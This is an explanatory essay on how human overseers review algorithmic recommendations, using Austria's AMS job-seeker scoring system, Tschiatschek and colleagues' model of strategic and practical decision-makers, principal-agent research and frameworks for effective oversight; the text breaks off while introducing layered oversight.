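# Explanations for the Human Overseers of Algorithmic Decisions

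## Algorithmic recommendations, their overseers and the explanations they get

An algorithmic decision-making system consists of software that scores a person's case and either recommends or makes a decision about it, together with the people and rules around that software. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) lists employment support, college admission, credit, refugee resettlement, predictions of reoffending and child welfare among its uses. In many of these settings, the organisation appoints a person, the overseer, to review each recommendation and accept, change or reject it.

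*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on people who decide with machine help, notes that full automation is often undesirable in high-stakes fields for safety, ethical and legal reasons, while people working alone can be inaccurate. As a compromise, the software offers a prediction or recommendation that a person is free to follow or ignore. It often also provides information to help the person judge that output, such as figures on the model's performance, a measure of its uncertainty, or an explanation.

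An explanation, in the broad sense, is any information that helps a person understand a recommendation, the system that produced it, or the system's purpose. Both a bar chart of the factors behind a score and a memo on why the agency bought the software are explanations.

### One case, from registration to outcome

Public employment services, the main example in Tschiatschek and colleagues' paper, show the whole chain clearly. In an invented case, a 47-year-old woman registers as unemployed. She has worked in shops for most of her life, left her last job two years ago to care for her father, and would like to retrain as a laboratory technician, which takes an expensive course. The service's database holds only some of the facts about her, perhaps her age, sex, previous jobs and care duties. These recorded facts are the features, the algorithm's inputs.

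The algorithm computes a prediction from the features. This is a statement about what will happen, such as a 20% chance that she will find work within three months. It then turns the prediction into a recommendation, a proposed action such as paying for the course or not paying for it. A caseworker reads the recommendation, talks to the woman and makes the decision, which is the action the service actually takes. The outcome is whether and when she finds work. It depends on the decision and on everything that was true of her at the start, including anything the database doesn't record.

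The caseworker may learn some of those missing facts in conversation, which is the usual argument for having a caseworker. These conversations can also introduce prejudice, since the caseworker may unintentionally react to a client's race or sex. Tschiatschek and colleagues add that caseworkers are experts on the labour market, not on algorithms, and that there are many of them, each covering, for instance, one region.

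Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires choosing a policy, a step that is easy to overlook. A low chance of finding work could be a reason to pay for the course, because the woman needs help, or a reason to refuse it, because the money would probably achieve more elsewhere. Data on job seekers cannot settle which, so somebody has to decide, as the Austrian employment service did.

### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

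The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment service, began work in 2016 on a system to compute job seekers' chances of finding work. Its official name was the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), but most people called it the AMS algorithm. A contractor, Synthesis, developed the model. A trial began in late 2018, and the service planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021.

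The software used regression, a statistical method in which each characteristic of a person raises or lowers a score. In a judgment on the system, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, listed ten inputs: age group, sex, country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's current case with the service. From these the software calculated a probability called the "integration chance". According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of the system, the service computed this probability when a person registered, and used separate versions of the model for people with patchy records, such as immigrants and young adults.

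*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the system's rules from technical and policy documents. The system made a short-term and a long-term prediction, then used fixed thresholds on both to sort people into three groups.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high chances | More than a 66% chance of at least 3 months' work within the next 7 months | Less, because these people would probably find work anyway |
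| B, medium chances | Everyone in neither A nor C | The bulk of the spending |
| C, low chances | Less than a 25% chance of at least 6 months' work within the next 2 years | Less, with supervision by an outside institution |

The service chose this split because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve hiring chances for people in groups A and C. In Austria, a low score therefore counted against giving someone an expensive course. The early plans may overstate how much group C stood to lose. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of a later ruling, reports that 90 to 95% of support measures were still open to these clients and that only costly specialised training was out of reach.

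Group B contains everyone not placed in another group. It includes both someone with a 65% chance on the short-term measure and someone with a 26% chance on the long-term one, and an adviser who sees only the label can't tell them apart.

The model drew heavy public criticism, much of it about how it treated women. An illustrative version in the published documentation gave "female" a weight of −0.14, which lowered women's scores, and the variable for care duties applied only to women. The head of the service replied that care duties had minimal effect on men's job prospects, and the service defended the model as a realistic picture of a harsh labour market. Allhutter and colleagues dispute that being realistic makes the model neutral, since people with particular aims chose its data, categories and methods. They have a point, and better statistics would not remove it, because even an accurate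 forecast of discrimination by employers does not settle what a public service should do with that forecast.

The service told its advisers to treat the result as a starting point. An adviser had to discuss the computed chances with the job seeker, record any disagreement from the job seeker in the support agreement, and then decide on the group. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted that the model left out motivation, capacity for self-help, addiction, debts and housing. The model divided education into only three levels, so an adviser had to weigh any finer detail of a person's qualifications. The service trained advisers to look for such gaps.

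The advisers also had tools that overseers elsewhere may lack. According to PPC Land, a computer-generated text explained the reasons for each classification, and a representative in each regional office could check a result that an adviser doubted. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction, and the offices monitored corrections to spot advisers who routinely accepted its classifications.

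The authorities and courts spent five years considering whether all this made the adviser the real decision-maker. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system from January 2021, because it saw no adequate legal basis for the data processing and argued that some decisions might rest on the computed profile alone. A federal court lifted the ban in December 2020 because advisers had the final say. Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. Following a new European Court of Justice ruling on credit scores, it held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it decisively shapes what happens next, even where a person formally decides. The federal court had never established how much weight the score carried against other considerations, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back.

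On 1 September 2025 the federal court again found for the service, this time holding that the advisers' part was substantive and that they were free, and sometimes obliged, to depart from the computed value. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) takes the ruling as support for continued use of the tool and adds that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. But according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had already forced the service to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and the head of the service has ruled out a revival. Use of the system never became compulsory.

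### Overriding, and relying too much

An override is an overseer's decision that departs from the recommendation. An Austrian adviser would have made one by moving a client from group C to group B. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This was the data protection authority's main worry about the advisers, because their appointments were short and they might routinely adopt the computed value.

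The service had some reason to want advisers to adopt the system's classification routinely. *An algorithm for the unemployed*, from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, concluded that the system would make counselling more efficient only if advisers mostly did so. An adviser who thinks hard about every result saves little time. The service also hoped to target its training budget better, which does not depend on speed in the same way, but the same adviser had to pursue both aims with the same system.

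In 2025 the court saw no sign that advisers would let the score determine their decisions despite their instructions. It cited the guidelines and controls, which are weaker evidence than a record of how often advisers caught a wrong score.

Organisations should want appropriate reliance, which means that overseers follow recommendations when they are right and override them when they are wrong. Frequent overriding does not cure automation bias. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Accepting them all yields 80 right decisions, and overriding only the 20 wrong ones yields 100. Overriding 20 at random would, on average, reverse 16 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right decisions, fewer than with no overseer. The perfect overseer and the random one have the same override rate. An organisation that counts overrides can therefore identify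 an overseer who never makes any, but it cannot tell from the count whether the other overseers' overrides improve decisions.

The sum also depends on somebody being able to say which recommendations are right. People can check a prediction, to some extent, by waiting to see what happens, but a recommendation is right or wrong only relative to the service's goals. Two advisers who agree on every fact about a client may still disagree about whether she should get the course.

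### What an explanation covers, and who it is for

Researchers distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. For the woman who wants to be a laboratory technician, a local explanation might be that her age and two years out of work lowered her score, while the regional labour market raised it. Austrian advisers received this kind of explanation for each classification. A global explanation covers the model's inputs, weights and thresholds, and perhaps how often it errs and for which groups.

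The Austrian documentation, which listed −0.14 for women, was a global explanation, and it set off much of the public argument. Local explanations probably would not have done so. In a single file, a small deduction for sex looks like one factor among ten, whereas the published model showed that the deduction applied to all women.

An overseer can use both local and global explanations. With only the local explanation, an adviser can check whether the facts on file are correct, but cannot tell whether the model does badly for people who return to work after caring for a relative. The global explanation shows that the model records education in only three levels, but the adviser has to look at a client's own case to judge whether this distorted her score.

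The audience for an explanation matters as much as its coverage. A person affected by a decision has reason to ask why it was made, whether the facts about her are correct and how she can object. Austrian job seekers were to hear their result in an interview, could have their disagreement put on record and could take a complaint to an ombudsman. An overseer, by contrast, judges other people's cases, one after another, and has to decide each time how far to trust the software. For example, a job seeker may want to know about a health impairment entry in her record because it is out of date. Her adviser also needs to know whether the model tends to underrate people with that entry, and what the service wants done for them. A letter that serves the job seeker well could therefore give the adviser almost no useful information.

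Tschiatschek and colleagues observe that much of the research on explanation was not designed for either of these people. It typically explains a model's input data, performance and weights to developers or data scientists. An adviser may need some of that information. But suppose the Austrian software had put the would-be technician in group C, and her adviser, impressed by her determination, had moved her to group B so that she could take the course. The model had no data on motivation, so the override may have corrected a real error. But the prediction may also have been sound, and the adviser, unaware of why the service was withholding expensive courses from group C, may have spent scarce money in a way the policy was meant to prevent. A list of the factors behind her score would not show which of these had happened. What must an adviser know for the decisions to serve the purpose for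 which the service introduced the system?

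## How intended values get lost between policy and individual decisions

The head of an employment service decides once, for every client, which system to use and what it should achieve, while an adviser decides about clients one at a time. Tschiatschek and colleagues call someone in the head's position the strategic decision-maker and the overseer, here the adviser, the practical decision-maker. The latest version of their paper, from August 2024, uses these terms, but the version for a machine-learning workshop that July used "supervisor" and "agents".

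Intended values are the goals and trade-offs that the strategic decision-maker wants the decisions as a whole to realise. The decisions may fail to realise these values even if the algorithm reflects them well and the overseer is competent and honest.

### A model with two decision-makers

In the model, each step from registration to outcome has a symbol. The table applies the model to the invented client who wants to retrain as a laboratory technician.

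| Symbol | Meaning | The would-be technician |
|---|---|---|
| Sₜ | Her state now: everything that is true of her | Her whole situation on the day she registers |
| Xₜ | The features: the recorded part of her state | Age, previous jobs, care duties |
| Hₜ | Everything about her that the features leave out | Her determination, her manner in an interview |
| Pₜ | The algorithm's prediction | A 20% chance of work within three months |
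| T̃ₜ | The recommended treatment | Do not pay for the course |
| Tₜ | The treatment she actually gets | The adviser pays for the course |
| Sₜ₊₁ | Her next state | In work as a technician, or still looking |

The algorithm has no access to H, while the overseer observes some of it, which can improve or worsen the decision. Changes in the law could also affect the client's next state, but Tschiatschek and colleagues leave them out for simplicity.

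The strategic decision-maker's part is to choose an algorithm, A, from those available. In the model, that means picking the one with the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + w₂ρ₂(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

Here g is the main objective, such as the number of people who find work. Each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is a weight for how much that statistic matters. A statistic that ought to be small, such as a gap between groups, gets a negative weight.

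The weights set how much of one outcome the service would give up for another. Suppose one algorithm would get 60 of every 100 clients into work but leave men's employment rate 10 percentage points above women's, while another would get 58 into work and leave a gap of 4 points. If each point of the gap has a weight of −0.2, the algorithms score 58 and 57.2, and the service should choose the first. If the weight is −0.5, they score 55 and 56, and it should choose the second.

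Real organisations often have no such formula, partly because people find it hard to articulate their values. Even with a perfect formula, comparing algorithms by their recommendations would be a problem, because the statistics depend on the treatments people actually get. A strategic decision-maker who compares algorithms this way is scoring the treatments people would get if overseers always agreed with the algorithm.

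### What overseers can do to the plan

Tschiatschek and colleagues make two formal observations. The first is that if nothing constrains the overseers, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which values the decisions realise. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because an overseer who may change any recommendation can implement any policy. But it describes what overseers could do, and actual advisers have instructions, training and managers.

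The second observation is that even when overseers may change only a limited share, ε (epsilon), of the recommendations, a strategic decision-maker who ignores the overseers can choose the wrong algorithm.

Suppose a service has 1,000 clients and can choose between two algorithms. Algorithm 1 is right in 85% of cases (150 mistakes) and algorithm 2 in 83% (170 mistakes). The overseer may change 5% of recommendations, which is 50 cases. Algorithm 1's mistakes come from events that nobody could foresee, such as a factory closing, so the overseer can't spot any of them and accuracy stays at 85%. Algorithm 2 is often wrong about clients' motivation, which the overseer can notice in conversation. The overseer corrects 50 of these mistakes and raises accuracy to 88%. A service that compared the algorithms without the overseer would pick algorithm 1, and its accuracy would be three percentage points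 lower than with algorithm 2.

The proof has the same structure. It needs only one possible case in which the algorithm that is better on paper is worse in use, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. It also treats accuracy as the only objective, so F(A) equals g(A), with no social statistics. The overseer in the proof has exactly the same goal as the strategic decision-maker and does the job well. The loss comes from the strategic decision-maker's failure to anticipate a helpful overseer, so the proof supports a point about choosing software more directly than it supports the paper's larger claim about conflicting values.

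A service also can't count on the overseer to add five points. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a person to an automated system made people more willing to use it but lowered its accuracy.

Since nobody knows in advance how overseers will behave, Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest a cautious way to choose:

A* = arg max over A of [ min over π in Π(A) of F(π) ]

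Here π is a treatment policy, a complete rule for who gets what, and Π(A) is the set of policies that overseers could bring about if the service used algorithm A. The strategic decision-maker works out the worst result overseers could cause under each algorithm, then picks the algorithm whose worst result is best.

In the example, the worst possible overseer would use all 50 changes to reverse correct recommendations. Algorithm 1 would fall to 80% and algorithm 2 to 78%, so the cautious rule selects algorithm 1 and gives up the 88% that a good adviser would have achieved with algorithm 2. When accuracy is the only goal and the limit on changes is the same throughout, the worst case lowers every algorithm's accuracy by the same five points, so the rule never changes their ranking. The rule becomes useful when the overseer can do more damage with some algorithms than with others, which can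 easily happen once the formula includes statistics about groups.

### Small changes and well-meant corrections

Tschiatschek and colleagues used simulations to study conflicting values. They used a well-known set of 506 records about housing around Boston, each with 13 features. They trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, to predict whether an area's typical home value was above or below the median for the whole set. A prediction of "above" stood for a favourable decision.

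They treated two features as sensitive, the property tax rate and what they describe as the proportion of Black residents. During training, a classifier was penalised if the areas it favoured differed on average from the whole population in either feature. This pushes it towards demographic parity, a fairness measure met when groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. The strategic decision-maker's weights were 0.5 for the racial feature and 0.25 for the tax rate.

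Tschiatschek and colleagues used a simulation to test how far an overseer's values could differ from these without changing many decisions. A second classifier, trained with other weights, represented the overseer. Many pairs of weights produced decisions that differed from the original ones in at most 1% of cases, or about five of the 506. They conclude that an overseer who changes even 1% of recommendations "blurs" the intended values, because the final decisions could have come from any of a wide range of priorities.

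If two sets of priorities disagree about only five cases, the choice between them may matter little or a lot, depending on which cases they are. For example, a service with 1,000 clients, 30 of them recent immigrants, might want to offer courses to immigrants and others at the same rate of 30%. Its algorithm would recommend courses for 9 immigrants and 291 other people. If an overseer cancelled just those nine, the decision would change for 0.9% of clients, so accuracy could move by at most 0.9 percentage points, but the immigrants' rate would drop from 30% to zero. A cap on overrides therefore limits the damage to overall accuracy but gives a small group very little protection.

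The simulation also implies that overseers can't learn the intended values from the recommendations alone. If many sets of priorities produce nearly the same recommendations, an adviser who has seen hundreds of recommendations may still not know which priorities the service has.

In the other simulation, Tschiatschek and colleagues modelled the overseer as an expert with no agenda. They picked some of the classifier's recommendations at random and changed the wrong ones to match the recorded outcome. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The social statistics got worse as they corrected more recommendations, and they attribute this to bias in the data.

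Correcting an algorithm's mistakes can undo the policy it was designed to carry out. Suppose a service offers courses to people who are likely to find work afterwards, and has 100 male and 100 female clients. Going by past outcomes, 60 of the men and 40 of the women would succeed. The service wants equal rates, so it has the algorithm recommend 50 men and 50 women. Even at its best, the algorithm must then pass over 10 men who would succeed and include 10 women who would not, so it is right in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. An adviser with excellent judgment spots and corrects all 20 mistakes. Each correction raises accuracy by half a percentage point and widens the gap between men and women by one point. Accuracy reaches 100%, but the service is back to recommending 60 men and 40 women, the unequal rates it wanted to change.

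The adviser in this example met the usual standard for overseers. The service had accepted some errors in order to treat people equally, but the adviser didn't know this and mistook them for faults in the software. The corrections would not have done this harm if past outcomes had been the same for men and women, so the danger is greatest where a service is trying to change an existing pattern.

The results also varied widely from run to run, even with the same share of corrections. The number of overrides is therefore as poor an indicator of the social statistics as it is of accuracy. In a further simulation with several local overseers, each overseer could serve a district well while the combined result missed the overall goal.

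These results show that a few changes can shift the realised values, but not how far real advisers would shift them. The records describe residential areas, not jobseekers, and no treatment changes anyone's future. Classifiers and random corrections replaced human advisers, who would tire, talk to colleagues and might also read their instructions. Tschiatschek and colleagues chose the housing data partly because most public employment datasets contain no information about individuals. They found one exception, about students in the Philippines, but could not establish how its compilers had collected the data or exactly what its employment label meant.

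### Four things to explain

The model also gives a way to sort explanations, by how much of the process they cover. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish four objects of explanation, labelled E1 to E4:

- E1 is the prediction, for instance why the would-be technician has a 20% chance of finding work.
- E2 is the recommendation, including why a 20% chance leads to a refusal of the course.
- E3 is the decision after the overseer has acted.
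- E4 is the change in society that such decisions bring about over time.

Most existing methods deal with E1 and E2. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, produce feature attributions, which show how much each input raised or lowered the score. These might help an adviser notice an outdated entry about a client's health, but they would not have helped the adviser who undid the equal rates, because the reason for those rates lay in the service's aims, not in any client's file.

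Tschiatschek and colleagues support this with a thought experiment about an overseer who knows everything about each client and can predict perfectly whether a course would lead to a job. If the service only wants as many people in work as possible, the overseer can set a threshold and apply it. But the service may also want to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications, in which case a simple threshold may be the wrong rule. The overseer can't work out which of these the service wants from knowledge of the clients alone.

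E3 therefore has to inform overseers of the intended values and inform the strategic decision-maker of what overseers do with the recommendations. Overseers' behaviour is hard to describe because they respond to things that no database records, such as a client's appearance. One suggestion is that any account of the algorithm given to managers should warn that overseers may change the results. Another is to show managers the results under the worst behaviour that the rules allow. For the service with 30 immigrant clients, this would show that a 1% allowance is enough to cancel every immigrant's course.

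E4 adds effects over time, since a decision can serve the service's goals this year and work against them later. A service that favours clients who are easy to place might raise employment quickly while the others fall further behind and become harder to help. Explaining such effects requires forecasting them with economic models or simulations, and being open about how uncertain the forecasts are. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a display of expected employment by age group under different patterns of overseer behaviour. Their simulations cover a single step, so they contain no example of a long-term effect.

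The case for E3 and E4 rests on reasoning and the simulations. Nobody in the study received any explanation, so the study can't show whether advisers who had all four would decide differently.

### Overseers with aims of their own

Economists have long studied a similar difficulty, which they call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows things the principal doesn't and may have different goals. Tschiatschek and colleagues present their work as a study of this problem in cases where an algorithm supports the agent. The strategic decision-maker is the principal and the overseer is the agent.

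The principal influences the agent mainly by deciding how much freedom to give. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, the economist Bengt Holmström showed that the agent should have more discretion the more closely the agent's preferences match the principal's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) applies the idea to a setting where both sides can see an algorithm's prediction and the agent also has private information.

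Suppose a service would pay for a client's course if the chance of success were above 50%, while its adviser would pay if it were above 30%. They disagree about every client between 30% and 50%. The algorithm puts one client's chance at 40%, and the adviser then talks to her. If the conversation will move the estimate to either 20% or 70%, the service should let the adviser decide, because both would refuse at 20% and pay at 70%. If it can move the estimate only to 35% or 55%, the adviser will pay in either case, although the service, going by the algorithm's 40%, would have refused. Xu proves that, in general in the model, delegating benefits the principal (here, the service) only if the agent's (the adviser's) information can lead to either decision and the principal would agree with the agent each time.

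A rule that a person must always make the final decision would force the service to delegate in the 35%-or-55% case too. Xu shows that such rules can make decisions about some people worse than they would be with no human involved. The principal can even end up worse off when the agent becomes better informed, because the agent may act on the new information in cases where the principal would not. Explanations that tell overseers more about each case are therefore not always an improvement.

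Xu, however, assumes that both sides know each other's preferences. In the situation that Tschiatschek and colleagues describe, part of the problem is that the overseer doesn't know what the strategic decision-maker wants. Explaining the service's aims can fix that, but the overseer may still disagree with them. The adviser who restored the 60–40 split might have left the recommendations alone after a short briefing about equal rates, but an adviser who thinks equal rates are unfair to the better-qualified men could hear the same briefing and still restore the split.

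Some researchers would work around the disagreement by designing what the overseer sees. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) considers a loan manager with prejudices and a hiring manager who disregards the firm's affirmative action policy. An algorithm that learned how such managers respond could use its recommendations to steer them towards the firm's goal. That might suit the firm, but overseers are no longer much of a check on software that steers them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests a milder approach, in which the designer chooses which true facts about a case to point out. Because the designer doesn't alter the facts, this might work even between people who don't fully trust each other. However, the paper raises it only as a possible extension of its model.

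The strategic decision-maker is also an agent for others. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the organisations that build and use these systems act, to varying degrees, on the public's behalf, and may keep them secret for selfish reasons. Cofone and Strandburg would presume that an organisation should disclose more if its system shows lopsided error rates or strong differences between groups. Advisers who faithfully carry out their agency's aims could therefore still work against the public's, so whether the agency's aims should always prevail is a separate question.

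Some evidence from real institutions suggests that overseers pursue other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied criminal courts that introduced scores for the risk of reoffending. Judges changed their sentencing in response, but they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other objectives. The study found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier working paper with the same title identifies one of those objectives as leniency toward young defendants, which judges regularly showed despite these defendants' high risk of reoffending.

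These judges may have fully understood the scores. A judge who thinks young people deserve a second chance would still have that reason for leniency after reading a more detailed account of the risk. In simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but increased sentences for young defendants. So the policy lost some of its intended benefit, while young defendants received leniency that many people would consider a value in its own right.

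Employment services match the model more closely. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a randomised experiment from 2005 in several Swiss employment offices. Some caseworkers could see statistical predictions of how each client would fare in different programmes, and a control group could not. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, gives the sample as 35,390 jobseekers. The caseworkers were completely free to choose, as in the first of the two observations, and access to the predictions made no significant difference to what they did.

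Swiss unemployment insurance law puts rapid reintegration into work well ahead of lasting reintegration and gives no weight to personal wellbeing. In a questionnaire, around three-quarters of Swiss caseworkers chose a main goal other than rapid reintegration for low-skilled unemployed people. About 40% chose improving the client's personal situation, and 35% chose lasting reintegration. The remaining 25% chose rapid reintegration.

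Even so, the caseworkers may have disregarded the predictions for reasons other than their aims. Behncke and colleagues think that the caseworkers either ignored the system or were overconfident about their own experience. Earlier Swiss studies had found that caseworkers seemed no better than chance at choosing the programmes that would most improve clients' job prospects. That could happen if caseworkers had other goals, or if they wanted to maximise employment but couldn't tell which programme worked. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a caseworker advises relatively few people and often never learns what happened to them after they left the register. Better predictions might help caseworkers who lack that knowledge, if they use them, but would do little about a difference in goals.

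Behncke and colleagues describe a dilemma over how much discretion to give caseworkers. Caseworkers who are free to ignore a system may do so, or even sabotage it. If the service makes them follow it, they may lose motivation, and the service loses what they have learned from talking to clients. The researchers concluded that full discretion was unlikely to work, at least in a pilot, and that evaluating such a system properly would require incentives for caseworkers to follow its predictions.

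## Defining the overseer's role

An employment service needs to decide what its caseworkers are there to do before it can sensibly decide how much discretion to give them. Many organisations skip that first step, announcing that there is "a human in the loop" but leaving that person to work out what the role is.

### Why "a human in the loop" names no task

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the image of the loop to early diagrams of remotely controlled machines. Sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the motors change what the sensors pick up next. A person in that loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, however, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. An organisation can therefore use the phrase both for a person who makes decisions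 and for one who is only told about them. Wilson and colleagues add that most decision systems contain no loop, because the facts about a client come from many sources and the decision is not routinely sent back to those sources.

According to Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, European law had embraced a right to a human decision and American law was moving the same way, but no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. A talk by the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, shows that the phrase could cover several roles. A person might approve each output, watch the system and step in when necessary, make the decision with the system's support, or examine a result only after someone contests it. For the woman who wants to retrain as a laboratory technician, the first arrangement means that somebody looks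 at her file before anything happens, while the last means that somebody looks at it only if she complains.

### What the human is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes lawmakers might have for involving a person in algorithmic decisions. One person can serve several of them at once. The purposes that matter most for a caseworker are correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity and carrying responsibility.

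Overseers may need to correct an algorithm for different reasons. It may have a fact wrong. It may be right in general but wrong for a particular situation. For example, software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is available when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. Or the algorithm may be statistically accurate but reproduce a bias that society rejects.

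Crootof and colleagues point out that the overseer's purpose determines what powers the overseer needs. It also determines what the overseer needs to know, as the table shows for a caseworker.

| Purpose | What the caseworker must be able to do | What the caseworker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong fact | Change the result | Which facts the software used, and how to check them |
| Allow for an unusual situation | Change the result | What the model assumes and what it leaves out |
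| Correct bias | Change results or report a pattern | How results and errors differ between groups, and which differences the service wants to remove |
| Give reasons | Explain the result, even without power to change it | How the score led to the recommendation, and why the service has that rule |
| Protect dignity | Listen to the client and respond | The client's own account, and how she can contest the result |
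| Carry responsibility | Make a real choice | Whatever a careful person would need in order to make it |

A list of the factors behind a score would help with the first row and part of the second, but it would do little for a caseworker who has to give reasons. If the service refuses the course because it spends little on anyone in group C, a caseworker who knows only the factors may tell the client that her age counted against her, which is true of the score but leaves out the policy that turned the score into a refusal. Crootof and colleagues warn that unless the person understands the basis of the recommendation, the explanation is little more than an after-the-fact rationalisation.

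Views differ on what dignity requires. On the strong view, a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane, so the caseworker would need time with the client more than knowledge of the model. On the weaker view, the person matters because she does something useful, such as hearing facts that the database lacks. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, cites an old US Supreme Court principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. A caseworker who listens to the client but then has to enter the software's result would fail that test.

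Simply adding a human reviewer is a poor way to correct an algorithm's errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, at first with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped, but they still let through far too many false accusations. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but requiring a person's involvement doesn't define what they must check or what they need to check it.

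The remaining purposes on the list are taking over when a system fails, slowing it down, preserving somebody's job, helping people use the system, and standing in as a sign that the authorities have done something about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. They also observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs often say they are needed to correct errors. A stand-in needs no information, so an organisation that gives its overseers none may have wanted only a stand-in.

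### Deciding every case, or watching and stepping in

Overseers with the same purpose can have different roles in the decision process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles by what happens when the overseer does nothing. Someone is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, which the paper compares to a gate. Someone is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by itself but they can prevent, change or override them, like a switch. If a caseworker falls ill in a week when 40 clients are due for decisions, those clients wait if she is in the loop, but get whatever the software recommended if she is on the loop.

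A caseworker can oversee an algorithm's classifications in two roles, which can look almost the same on screen. In the first, no classification counts until she presses a button, though she may press it without looking. In the second, she has a period in which to object before the classification takes effect. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people in the second role who are prepared and able to intervene. They argue that such a person may protect clients better than one who has to approve everything and does so mechanically.

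The Austrian adviser seems to have been both. She was a gate because she had to discuss the result with the client and then decide on the group. But the service also trained her to look for gaps in the model and correct its results, as an outside observer would. Baum and Laux's scheme allows for this, because a person's position in it depends on which process is being considered. The software computed the "integration chance" without the adviser, who could only respond to it afterwards, but the final choice of group required her. The Austrian courts' long disagreement was partly about which of these steps counted as the decision.

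A person who holds both positions faces a conflict. A caseworker with a full waiting room wants workable decisions quickly, and the software helps her reach them, but as a monitor she is supposed to doubt it. Baum and Laux offer two remedies, though they expect neither to remove the conflict. An organisation can have an independent person review patterns across many cases, or it can design the software to show a caseworker where her judgment departs from an independent benchmark. The second remedy needs care in an employment service. A benchmark based on past outcomes would encourage caseworkers to undo a policy of equal rates for men and women, because that policy deliberately departs from them.

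### Four conditions for effective oversight

Whatever position a person holds, she may still be unable to do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
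- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role requires. A racist who overseers an admissions system and marks down highly ranked applicants of colour may have the other three.

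The first three conditions are the usual requirements for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Explanations mainly improve epistemic access. They don't help a caseworker whose manager reverses her overrides, and they help little if she is exhausted by her twentieth interview of the day. The conditions also distinguish two possible failings that would produce the same record of overrides. The adviser who restored the 60–40 split between men and women may not have known that the service wanted equal rates, in which case she lacked epistemic access, or she may have known and disagreed, in which case her intentions did not fit the role.

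A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who have to justify their decisions will often take more care. But if a caseworker has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she may avoid the report by accepting a recommendation she believes is wrong. A service could prevent this by asking for a short reason either way, though that would add time to every case.

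The conditions come from conceptual argument, not from observing overseers. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. The list is useful for finding what an overseer lacks, but it can't be used to predict how many errors she will catch once she meets every condition.

### Dividing oversight among several people

No single person is likely to meet these conditions for every risk. A caseworker who sees three or four parents returning to work each month cannot tell whether the model underrates such parents as a group. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers.

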